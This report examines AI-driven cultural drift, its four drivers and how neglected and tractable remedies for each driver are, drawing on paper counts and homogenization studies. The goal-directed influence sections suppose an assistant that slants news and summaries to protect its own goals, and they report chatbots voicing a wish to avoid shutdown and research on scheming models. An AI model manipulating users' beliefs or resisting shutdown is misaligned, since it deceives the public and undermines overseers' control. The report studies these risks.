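# Tractability and Neglectedness of Remedies for AI-Driven Cultural Drift

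## What is AI-driven cultural drift, and what drives it?

AI-driven cultural drift happens when the ideas, styles and values that spread through a society gradually shift toward what AI systems favor and away from what people would choose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft essays, advertisements and song lyrics, and other AI systems select which posts and films people see. A single suggestion or ranking has little effect, but millions with the same bias could change what a society reads, sings and believes.

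Researchers describe this change with terms from cultural evolution, a field that studies culture roughly as biologists study species. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann et al., 2023) defines culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect their behavior, such as a recipe, a slang word, a chord progression or a belief about marriage. People produce new variants of these, pass them on (often with mistakes), and select among them by adopting some and ignoring the rest. Variants also depend on one another for their meaning. In an example from *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026), ripped jeans can signal punk rebellion or casual trendiness, and a few decades earlier they might have suggested poverty.

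One word needs care. In cultural evolution "drift" usually means random change, which no selection guides. The drift at issue here has a direction.

### The limit that human hosts set

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for worrying about AI-driven cultural drift. It starts from the fact that culture has always needed people. Some cultural variants spread because they benefit whoever holds them, as a good recipe or a system of money does, while others spread by coercion or by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Both kinds have needed living people to carry them, which roughly limited the harm they could do. When a practice ruined its community, healthier neighbors tended to outcompete that community, and the practice vanished with it. Even so, plenty of ideologies did terrible damage before they failed.

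Earlier technologies left culture dependent on people. The printing press changed European culture enormously, but it could not write a pamphlet or judge whether one was worth reading. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace people in every role they play in cultural evolution: producing variants, passing them on and selecting among them. People and companies have ordinary incentives to let it do so. AI-made content is cheap, companies can tailor it to each customer, and AI companions are often more patient than friends.

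As AI systems take on more of this work, variants may begin to succeed for new reasons, for instance because an AI system can easily interpret or transmit them. An ideology that AI systems keep in circulation could also go on harming people after it would once have run out of followers. In a milder outcome, human culture flourishes but moves to the margins. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more elaborate art and wider distribution than before but little influence in the states around them. At the extreme, AI systems pass most culture among themselves, and people can no longer follow it.

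How fast people would lose their place is uncertain. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly a conceptual argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes without saying so. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If so, people would stay involved for some time, and the old ceiling would rise slowly instead of disappearing.

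Competition between communities might also still limit some of this drift, as it once did. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) presents a simulation in which some people let AI produce most of their output, while others take suggestions from it but remain the main producers. Heavy users win when individuals compete, even though they reduce the variety that later innovation depends on, but lighter users can win when groups compete, provided that the boundaries between groups are strong. Such boundaries look hard to maintain online, since AI-generated content crosses borders effortlessly, as Sahoo (2026) observes in *Memetic Capture*.

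Sahoo, who builds on Kulveit's argument, also explains why people might not resist drift. Culture shapes what people want, so they may experience drift as a change in their tastes rather than a loss. This also complicates the definition of drift, because "what people would choose" is itself partly a product of culture. No study avoids this problem completely. As a workable substitute, researchers can already compare an AI system's choices with those of human judges, or what a feed shows people with what they say they want to see.

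Brinkmann and colleagues describe the same shift without assuming that it ends badly. They define "machine culture" as culture that machines mediate or generate, and they argue that intelligent machines are changing the production, transmission and selection of cultural variants all at once. In their best example, a positive one, the AI system AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that it estimated a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional play, which had barely improved since 1950, then rose sharply, and players began to find moves that neither earlier professionals nor AlphaGo had used.

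*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) provides similar evidence from a laboratory experiment, which compared 15 populations made up only of people with 15 that had three machines in their first generation. Strategies found by the machines persisted across generations when people rarely discovered them on their own but could easily learn and teach them. AI can therefore influence culture without causing harmful drift, as it did when Go players adopted the new moves because they won games.

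### Four drivers

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) call AI "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture" in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. AI can tilt culture in either role, and this can have four separate causes.

**Shared model bias** is the tendency of different AI models to produce similar content because their data and training are similar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. When Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked for a description of a line of slim iPhone cases, models from two rival companies both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The cause lies somewhere in training, but nobody has identified it precisely. Jiang and colleagues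 suggest shared data pipelines, or training text that other models wrote. The size of the effect is also disputed. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and neither study collected metaphors from people, who may also favor rivers.

**Commercial pressure** is platforms' incentive to show whatever keeps people engaged. It comes from their business model and predates chatbots. Someone who opens an app to see what friends are doing may find a stranger's furious post about the other political party. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter (now X) by comparing its engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to political opponents, and users did not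 prefer the political posts it selected for them.

An **AI curator** is an AI system that ranks, recommends, selects or judges content or people. Its judgment can tilt culture even where nobody profits from the result. For example, a shopper might ask an assistant to choose between two listings for the same desk lamp, one written by a person and one by a language model. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of choice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that in the later published version of that study, five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. This tendency of language models to choose what comes with AI-written text more often than human judges do is called AI–AI bias. It differs from self-preference, a model's preference for its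 own output, which Żatuchin looked for in the same data but did not detect.

A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks is also an AI curator, so this driver can be hard to distinguish from commercial pressure. The two differ in where the preference comes from. The feed's ranking follows what people click on, because clicks earn money. The shopping assistant has no click data, and its choice is influenced by something in the prose itself.

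**Goal-directed influence** occurs when an AI system shapes what people believe or value to reach a goal of its own. In a hypothetical case, a popular assistant plays down arguments for restricting AI whenever users ask about the news, because a restriction would interfere with its goal. As a partial precedent, Brinkmann and colleagues report that training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is adjusted toward the higher-rated ones, has led chatbots to express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown. Expressing that desire is very different from trying to change public opinion, and the case for this driver rests more on reasoning about future systems than the case for the other three does.

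A slant in a model's output does not by itself show that the model has a goal. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 rewrote people's posts on contested subjects to improve them, and the rewriting shifted the average stance on every topic tested. But the models tended to push posts against atheism even though they expressed a favorable opinion of it. This mismatch looks more like a side effect of training than a plan.

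Removing one of these causes would not remove the others. A charity could run a feed without advertising, and the posts would still be similar if members drafted them with the same few models. A platform could ban AI-written text and still promote posts that provoke rage. An assistant with no aim beyond its user's request could still choose an AI-written listing over a human-written one.

AI output also ends up in the data that trains later models. Dehghani, a researcher quoted by USC Dornsife, says that as people rely more on these systems, more of the output becomes shared knowledge and then training material, so "the cycle reinforces itself". Kulveit and colleagues describe an early case, which they say did little actual harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat produced a volatile, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists published the conversations, the text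 entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now slip into Sydney-like behavior after a few lines of prompting.

This loop amplifies the four drivers and isn't a fifth, since it mostly repeats whatever bias is already in the material. The same applies to model collapse, in which repeated training on machine-made text can narrow a model's output until only a few traits remain. Collapse can happen without advertisers or AI systems with goals, but it is still a compounded form of shared model bias, one of the four drivers, because as Brinkmann and colleagues explain it, collapse grows out of a bias toward common patterns that each round of training strengthens.

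### One essay, from draft to audience

A nurse might ask a chatbot for help with an essay about night shifts that she hopes to publish in a magazine. She asks for an image to convey the slow hours before dawn and gets a river. Other writers also get a river that week, which is an example of shared model bias. She then asks the chatbot to polish a paragraph on staffing, and the revision makes a slightly different argument from hers.

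A magazine that receives more submissions than its editors can read might use a language model to draw up the shortlist. If AI–AI bias, the tendency of models to favor AI-written text, carries over from product listings to essays, a draft polished with AI would have an edge over one its author wrote alone. That is far from certain, because in the data that Żatuchin reanalyzed, models chose the AI-written version less often for film summaries and paper abstracts than for products.

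After the essay is published, one bitter sentence about hospital managers draws hundreds of replies on social media, so the feed shows that sentence to many people who never see the gentle ending. Commercial pressure thus determines which part of the essay spreads. It may also shape the next essay, because writers learn what gets wide distribution and adjust.

Many readers ask an assistant for a summary instead of opening the essay. If the essay criticizes the hospital's scheduling software, and the assistant omits the criticism because wider trust in AI serves one of its goals, that would be goal-directed influence. A system with such a goal could pursue it wherever it writes or selects text, including earlier, when the nurse was drafting the essay or the magazine was choosing what to publish. An assistant without that goal might omit the same passage for lack of space, and a reader could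 not tell the difference.

The other steps are ordinary. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes AI systems summarizing, ranking and regenerating content as it moves between text, images and video. It reports that by default such pipelines compress meaning toward what is most familiar. A song would take a similar route, with a streaming playlist in place of the magazine. Eventually the essay, the excerpts and the summaries may all become training data.

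### Judging where more effort would help

People deciding which problems to put money or work into often compare them on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort, such as a doubling, would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives.

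A driver of cultural drift can score differently on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Goal-directed influence, for example, could matter enormously and still be a poor choice for a new researcher if nobody knew how to make progress on it. Neglectedness matters because five more people would double a field of five but enlarge a field of a thousand by only 0.5%. A nearly empty field may be a good opportunity, or it may be empty because capable people tried and gave up. The relevant question for someone choosing what to do is how much one more researcher, campaigner or dollar would add to existing efforts.

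Tractability is the hardest of these to judge in advance. Three tests make the judgment less of a guess.

1. **Can anyone measure the remedy's effect?** Measuring culture as a whole is probably too much to ask. Brinkmann and colleagues call it an open grand challenge to find good metrics for the cultural impact of machines, and Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that the models researchers use to describe a culture now also act within it, which makes its future course harder to predict. Public complaints are a poor gauge if drift conceals itself in the way that Sahoo describes. A remedy needs something humbler, a number that moves when one driver weakens, such as the gap between AI and human judges in the product test.

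2. **Does someone hold the lever?** A lever is something that a named actor can change and whose effect on a driver researchers can measure. A platform's ranking rule qualifies, because the company's engineers can rewrite it. The public's general taste for the familiar does not, because nobody is in charge of it. Holding a lever is no guarantee of wanting to pull it, and with commercial pressure the holder is usually the company that profits from the present setting.

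3. **Has something like it worked before?** A precedent shows that a remedy can survive contact with real companies and real users, which a laboratory result cannot. This test is hard on new problems. No one has yet had to stop an AI system from steering a culture toward its own goals, so a missing precedent says less about that driver than it would about feeds, which platforms have been adjusting for years.

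## Who already works on each driver?

The hard part of measuring neglectedness is deciding whom to count. Thousands of researchers work close to the four drivers of cultural drift, on fairness, alignment, search or recommendation, but most of them have no particular reason to think about culture. Counting them all will make every driver look crowded, while counting only people who study cultural drift by name will be just as misleading, because all four drivers will look nearly empty.

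### Two large fields that mostly study something else

Fairness research, the largest part of AI ethics, checks whether AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others. Alignment research, a large part of AI safety, tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted both by collecting 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second pass removed papers that mentioned a safety or ethics concern only in passing.

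The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers, which had grown from 318 to 1,213. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the whole period, 85% come from 2024 and 2025.

Silva and Oduro did the count to test their claim that safety research ignores anti-Black racism. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. For cultural drift, their breakdown by subject is more useful. None of its 39 subjects is culture, the similarity of different models' output, or AI systems' preference for AI-made content. The table lists the closest subjects, matched rather generously to the four drivers.

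| Subject | Papers, 2020–2025 | Nearest driver |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harms and social bias | 690 | Shared model bias, where models repeat the same stereotype |
| Alignment training | 398 | Shared model bias and goal-directed influence, since training affects both |
| Misinformation and public discourse | 187 | Commercial pressure, where feeds spread false or inflammatory posts |
| Algorithmic and bias audits | 67 | AI curators |
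| Scheming and deception | 14 | Goal-directed influence |

Most papers in both fields study other subjects. Fairness and discrimination make up 42% of the ethics papers, and the largest subject among them is whether systems distribute things like loans and jobs fairly (883 papers). A researcher in that area could show that a résumé screener rejects too many women without testing whether it favors résumés written by a chatbot. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers.

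The safety papers' methods are also poorly suited to studying drift. Drift happens in what people read, adopt and pass on, so research on it eventually has to study people. About 1% of the safety papers did, or roughly 24 papers in six years, and even fewer used evidence from systems already in public use. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts. Ethics papers more often included human studies (10.5%) and evidence from deployed systems (4.8%).

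The count covers only main conference tracks, so it leaves out preprints, journals, workshops and company reports. It also leaves out the specialist conferences on search and recommendation, where much of the work on feeds and AI curators appears. The sorting is also imperfect. When a second model repeated the step that screens out side notes, the two models agreed 85% of the time, but chance could explain much of that agreement. A human check of the disagreements mostly supported the original labels.

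Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, then mapped which of the 20,690 authors had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, safety or ethics, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps.

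This split makes it harder to slow cultural drift. Ethics researchers have more experience with people and live systems, while safety researchers have more experience with the internals of models. A remedy for shared model bias, for example, would probably need both kinds of experience, because it involves changing how a model is trained and checking whether its users' writing becomes more varied.

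The figure of 20,690 authors also overstates how many people work on this continuously, because about 78% of them appear on only one of the papers. A student who helped with a single fairness project in 2021 counts as much as someone who has worked only on fairness since then.

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working on alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". That figure rests on a September 2025 estimate of about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 nontechnical staff, and nobody seems to have published a comparable update for 2026. Roytburg and Miller counted authors instead of jobs and found 9,634 who had written only on safety. So the technical side of the field has either 600 people or nearly 10,000, depending on whether one counts specialists with full-time posts or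 everyone who has written a paper. The lower figure leaves out professors who spend a third of their time on the subject, and the higher one includes many people who have since moved on to other work.

Spending is even harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours gives roughly $1 billion a year as an upper estimate for alignment and control, compared with hundreds of billions for building more powerful AI. Divided among 1,100 people, $1 billion is about $900,000 each. Computing costs might explain some of that, but probably the spending estimate is too high, the headcount is too low, or both.

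### Shared model bias: many with the skills, few with the job

Nobody appears to have counted the researchers who study why different models produce similar content. Examples of this work from 2025 and 2026 include the experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Schaeffer and colleagues that found the matching iPhone slogans and the river metaphors. Silva and Oduro's scheme has no category for such papers. They would probably fall under general machine learning, along with tens of thousands of unrelated papers, and so be left out of the totals for safety and ethics.

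The 690 papers on representational harms and social bias are only a partial substitute, because they are mostly about whether a model demeans or stereotypes a group. A model could pass every test for this and still give the nurse from the earlier example the same image it gives everyone else. The papers do overlap with work on cultural drift where the content that models share is itself a stereotype, or where the models all reflect the outlook of one part of the world. Another 42 papers, or seven a year across ten conferences, take Global South or decolonial perspectives, and they may come closest to culture in the everyday sense.

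Still, many researchers could work on shared model bias. The 398 papers on alignment training deal with a stage at which a developer could test for variety, and researchers in that field already know how to change a model's behavior, though most of them are trying to change other aspects of it. A funder who wanted more work on this driver might get it faster by persuading some of these researchers to measure variety too than by training newcomers.

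### Commercial pressure: the largest workforce, partly on the other side

More people almost certainly work on or around commercial pressure than any other driver, and they are the hardest to count. The two conference counts leave out RecSys, the main specialist conference on recommender systems, and SIGIR, the main one on search. Research on these systems also predates the current worry about AI. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), for instance, cites a 2017 paper on how to train a ranking system from biased clicks.

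Research on recommender bias is also a large field, but only a small part of it may address this driver. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed attempts to correct the biases that recommenders develop when they retrain on data shaped by their own recommendations. It found that most methods are evaluated over only one round of training and testing, which doesn't show what happens after the system has retrained many times. Correcting a bias is also a different task from changing what the recommender is for. For example, a feed can become much fairer to obscure musicians while still maximizing listening time.

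Platforms' ranking engineers are hard to count. They know the most about feeds and can change them directly, but their employers generally reward them for raising engagement. Counting them all as working on a remedy would therefore include people who create much of the pressure behind the drift. Some do work on user satisfaction or on reducing harmful content, but it is difficult to tell from outside a company how many.

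Regulators are the other large group. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which sets rules for online platforms, and Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act. Few people working on the other drivers have comparable legal power over whoever controls those drivers. But a regulator's total staff or budget would overstate the effort that goes into ranking, because the same institutions also handle illegal content, child protection and much else, including broadcasting in Ofcom's case. A useful estimate would count only the officials who work on ranking, which neither total shows.

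Academic research on rules is modest by comparison. Silva and Oduro found 140 ethics papers on regulation and standards and 21 safety papers on policy and governance, published over six years and covering every kind of AI. But their count excludes journals, where legal scholars mainly publish.

So more people work on commercial pressure than on any other driver, though how many more is uncertain. Academics, officials and campaigners have worked on feeds for years, which makes it easier for a newcomer to find colleagues and data but harder to be the first with an idea.

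### AI curators: about forty papers, and almost nobody working on adoption

Several groups study whether AI systems favor AI-made content, a question that barely existed before 2023. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and that paper's first author, Jan Kulveit, also co-wrote the AI–AI bias study with Laurito and colleagues. The broad argument about drift and the best-known experiment on this driver therefore come from the same small circle of researchers.

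*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies source bias, the tendency of a search system to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Most of the Beijing team work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one is at Baidu, the Chinese search company. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tests how language models judge résumés. The three researchers work at the University of Maryland, the National University of Singapore and Ohio State University. Żatuchin, who reanalyzed the AI–AI bias data, works in Tallinn and Wrocław.

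Reference lists give a rough idea of the total. For search, the review of earlier work by Huang and colleagues includes eight publications on source bias, among them the ones that, according to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), introduced the term. Their own paper makes nine. Five others bring the total to fourteen:

- *Training-Induced Bias*, which asks when in training the preference appears;
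- *Retrieval Collapses*, on what AI-made web pages do to search;
- *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), on older search systems that match words;
- *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on AI systems that grade search results;
- *Generative Ghost* (2025), on video search.

A second body of work concerns self-preference. Żatuchin cites 23 papers and letters on this and on AI–AI bias, four from 2024, nine from 2025 and ten from 2026. Xu and colleagues cite three earlier ones that Żatuchin does not. Including Żatuchin's own paper, the two bodies of work total 41. Since Żatuchin's careful list omits three, others must be missing from both lists, and the true number could easily be between 50 and 100.

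Many of the 41 have little to do with culture, however. AI developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and most of the self-preference papers address their worry that the grader will score its own work too highly. This bias may spoil a comparison between two chatbots without affecting what anyone reads. The clear exceptions are Laurito and colleagues, the letter and reply that followed in the same journal, and Xu and colleagues. With the fourteen on search, these four make about 18 publications that directly address whether AI systems choose AI-made content over human-made content.

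The 41 papers would represent about 34 years of work, equal to 11 people working full time for three years, if each had five authors who each spent two months on it. The 18 closest papers would represent about five people. The figure of five authors per paper comes from Żatuchin's references, which have slightly more than 100 different authors. Two months is a guess, but even doubling it would leave the total far below the 600 technical staff in AI safety, and one more full-time researcher would be a noticeable addition.

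The work is also very unevenly spread between measuring the bias, reducing it in the laboratory and getting anyone to adopt a remedy.

Most of the papers use measurements to show that a preference exists, in which systems, and under what conditions. Lately they have also begun to correct one another. Examples include Żatuchin's reanalysis and several papers it cites that found earlier estimates of self-preference too high. This is a sign of a healthy small field, but it also means that another demonstration that some model favors AI-written text would add little.

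At least eight of the 41 papers propose or test a way to reduce the bias. The earliest, *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023), retrained image search systems. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) corrected the scores that a search system gives to documents, without retraining the system. Other researchers changed the AI-written text, rewrote competing answers in one style before a model judged them, or instructed a résumé screener to ignore where a résumé came from. A newcomer could build on these methods. A later section covers how well they work.

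Almost no one seems to be working on adoption. Huang and colleagues used public datasets, and Xu and colleagues used simulated hiring and résumés written before generative AI became widespread. There is no public sign that a search engine, an online marketplace or a hiring company has installed one of these remedies and reported the result. Xu and colleagues write that existing fairness audits and regulations do not directly address the bias. A company could correct its ranking without telling anyone, and Baidu employs someone who has studied the problem.

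Unlike the papers above, work on adoption could involve asking the makers of hiring software to run the résumé test on their own products and publish the gap, persuading an auditing body to add the test to its standard checks, or negotiating a trial with a search company. None of this requires a new discovery about language models, and academics get little credit for it, which may be why so few have tried.

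Some businesses have a reason to learn what AI systems favor and supply it. One of the papers that Żatuchin cites worked out the preferences of AI search engines to help websites adapt to them. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest in the paper. Such work can help a small shop that wants an assistant to find it. But it teaches writers to suit the AI systems' preferences without changing them, so a census shouldn't count it as effort against the driver.

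"Almost no one works on this" is therefore wrong about measurement, an exaggeration about laboratory remedies, and probably right about adoption.

### Goal-directed influence: 14 papers or 600 people

Very few conference papers deal with AI systems that have goals of their own, although this is the best-known worry in AI safety. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception, two on control (keeping an AI system in check even if it has bad goals), 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities and one on biological risk. Together these make up 1.3% of the safety papers. The total is certainly larger, because the count excludes reports and preprints, where AI companies and safety nonprofits publish much of this research.

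Even so, most of that research is about whether a system would deceive its supervisors, for example by hiding its abilities during a test. Studying whether a system could slowly change what millions of people believe, one reasonable-sounding answer at a time, also requires evidence about audiences, which safety researchers rarely collect.

Few groups think about AI's effect on society as a whole. 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment names four organizations where someone might do relevant research: the Prague group, Forethought Research, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities. Coefficient Giving mainly funds other organizations and is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. The profile covers the loss of human influence over economies and governments as well as culture, so only part of this small effort concerns cultural drift. Not all of that part concerns AI systems with goals,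 since Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if AI systems follow instructions.

The list is incomplete and the profile is explicitly exploratory, but the profile does suggest that the work is at an early stage. It mainly recommends more research, because the best interventions are still unclear. It also repeats a proposal from Kulveit and colleagues to develop measures of human and AI influence on culture, which a field with an established research program would already have. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that only "tens of people" focus directly on the use of AI to concentrate power, a neighboring problem that it ranks among the three most pressing in the world.

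Whether this driver is neglected depends on how much general alignment research counts as work on it. A fairness researcher who makes a loan system treat men and women equally does nothing about cultural drift, but an alignment researcher who finds a reliable way to prevent hidden goals removes the cause of goal-directed influence, even if the work never mentions culture. If most alignment research has a fair chance of producing such a method, all 600 technical staff count, and one more would increase the workforce by less than 0.2%. If the methods fail to catch a system whose influence is slow and spread over millions of conversations, the relevant workforce is closer to the handful of people who study that case, and one more would increase it substantially.

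## Can the biases that AI models share be reduced?

The biases that AI models share can probably be reduced, at least by the measures researchers use. A user can get more varied answers from a model by rewording a request, and developers have several ways to make variety the default. It is less clear whether the extra variety consists of new ideas or only new wording, and what would lead a company to offer it.

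### Why separately built models give similar answers

Most developers train their models to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, and much of that text comes from the same public web. If rivers are the most common metaphor for time on the web, models trained on it all start out slightly more likely to compare time to a river. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares AI systems' legal judgments with people's, adds that the models have similar architectures and go through overlapping fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

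Training on human ratings then strengthens that preference. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to find an answer more helpful when its wording was more probable under a model without this later training. People like familiar text, so a model trained on their ratings becomes more conventional.

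According to Zhang and colleagues, when several answers are equally good, training raises each answer's original probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here γ = 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text (about 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to estimate it) and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the answer that was already most likely becomes more likely. If a model starts with rivers at 50%, thieves at 25% and weavers at 25%, a γ of 2 raises rivers to 67%, and a γ of 5 raises them to 94%.

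Two companies' models can develop the same bias without either company copying the other. If both companies train on the same web text and hire raters who like familiar prose, an answer that was only slightly favored at first can become nearly the only one either model gives.

Ratings are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open model whose makers released versions from each stage of training. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the original text predictor to 20.8% after the model learned to imitate sample answers, and then to 10.8% after training on preferences, so most of the loss came before the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites contrary work by Liu, in which the imitation stage preserved diversity and the preference stage destroyed it. The stage that reduces diversity most probably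 differs between model families, so a fix for one company's model might not work on another's.

Models may also grow alike by training on each other's output. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why different companies' models resemble each other, but they did not test it. The amount of AI-written text available for training is growing. According to figures collected in *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), AI systems had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and had helped write up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late that year. *Technohybridism* also describes research in which developers avoided model collapse by adding machine-made text to human text instead of replacing the human text. That protects a model from its own output, but it would not make different companies' models less alike.

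### How similar are they?

The usual measure of diversity is based on the average similarity between answers. A program called an embedding model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Averaging this over every pair of answers and subtracting the result from 1 gives a diversity score.

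Suppose a model compares time to a river, then a stream, then a thief. The river and the stream might have a similarity score of 0.90, while the thief scores 0.70 with the river and 0.71 with the stream. The average is 0.77, so diversity, which is one minus the average, is 0.23. If the model uses a weaver instead of the stream and every pair scores 0.70, diversity rises only to 0.30, although all three ideas are now different.

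These scores are invented, but 0.70 is realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically score between 0.70 and 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, a length and a tone.

The best-known result is less dramatic than it first looks. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Those scores look very high because unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request would score about 0.71 even if their ideas were different. There is still a real effect, because pairs of answers in the study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with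 different ideas.

In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven AI models from seven companies. One test asks for unusual uses of a household object, such as a fork. Individually, the models' answers were slightly more original than people's, but they resembled each other far more than people's answers did. The models' diversity score was 0.459, against 0.738 for people. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, to remove differences in style, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people.

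Those models date from 2024. The newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, consistent with the earlier result from Jiang and colleagues, so the problem does not seem to be going away by itself.

Similar models matter for culture only if they make people's work similar too. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, then wrote an email asking a boss for leave. Some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

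The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. Both groups moved toward each other, but Indians using AI moved closer to Americans' unaided writing than Americans using AI did to Indians'. A simple program that guessed the writer's country was right for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of assisted ones. For emails, which lack revealing cultural references such as biryani or Bollywood stars, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

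The system always suggested Christmas as the first festival and pizza or sushi as the first food. No Indian who wrote without the system chose sushi, but it appeared in three of the assisted essays. Assisted descriptions of Diwali mentioned warmth and family gatherings instead of the worship of Lakshmi.

This is good evidence that one model's defaults can pull writers in different countries toward one style, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2,784 comparisons of unaided essays came from only 53 writers, so they are far from independent, and the statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is.

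Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote short essays, and the similarity of their ideas rose from 0.735 when they worked alone to 0.748 with one AI assistant. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6,875 essays and found that AI help made them better and more alike, to a degree that depended on how the writer used it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports no homogenization, even though AI-written text had clearly entered the students' essays. People evidently filter what a model offers them, so only some of the large gap between models and people shows up in what people finally write.

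### Getting more variety from an existing model

Increasing the randomness with which a model picks each word, the obvious remedy, works poorly. When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method that allows more randomness while screening out improbable words, 81% of answer pairs still scored above 0.7 for similarity. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) likewise finds that the common rules for adding randomness often fail to recover meaningful diversity.

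Changing the request works better. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, the user asks for five answers with a probability for each, and can ask for only improbable ones. Even a model that always gives the most typical reply would then produce a range of jokes about coffee instead of the same one each time. When asked directly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye," one model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

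The method raised diversity scores for poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times their level under direct requests. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people's ratings rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for pairs of poems and from 1.83 to 3.01 for pairs of jokes.

But asking for five jokes without probabilities got 2.93, which is nearly all of the gain. The probabilities added more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on questions with many valid answers and found that it did no better than asking the model for all the valid answers. Most of the benefit may therefore come from asking for a list.

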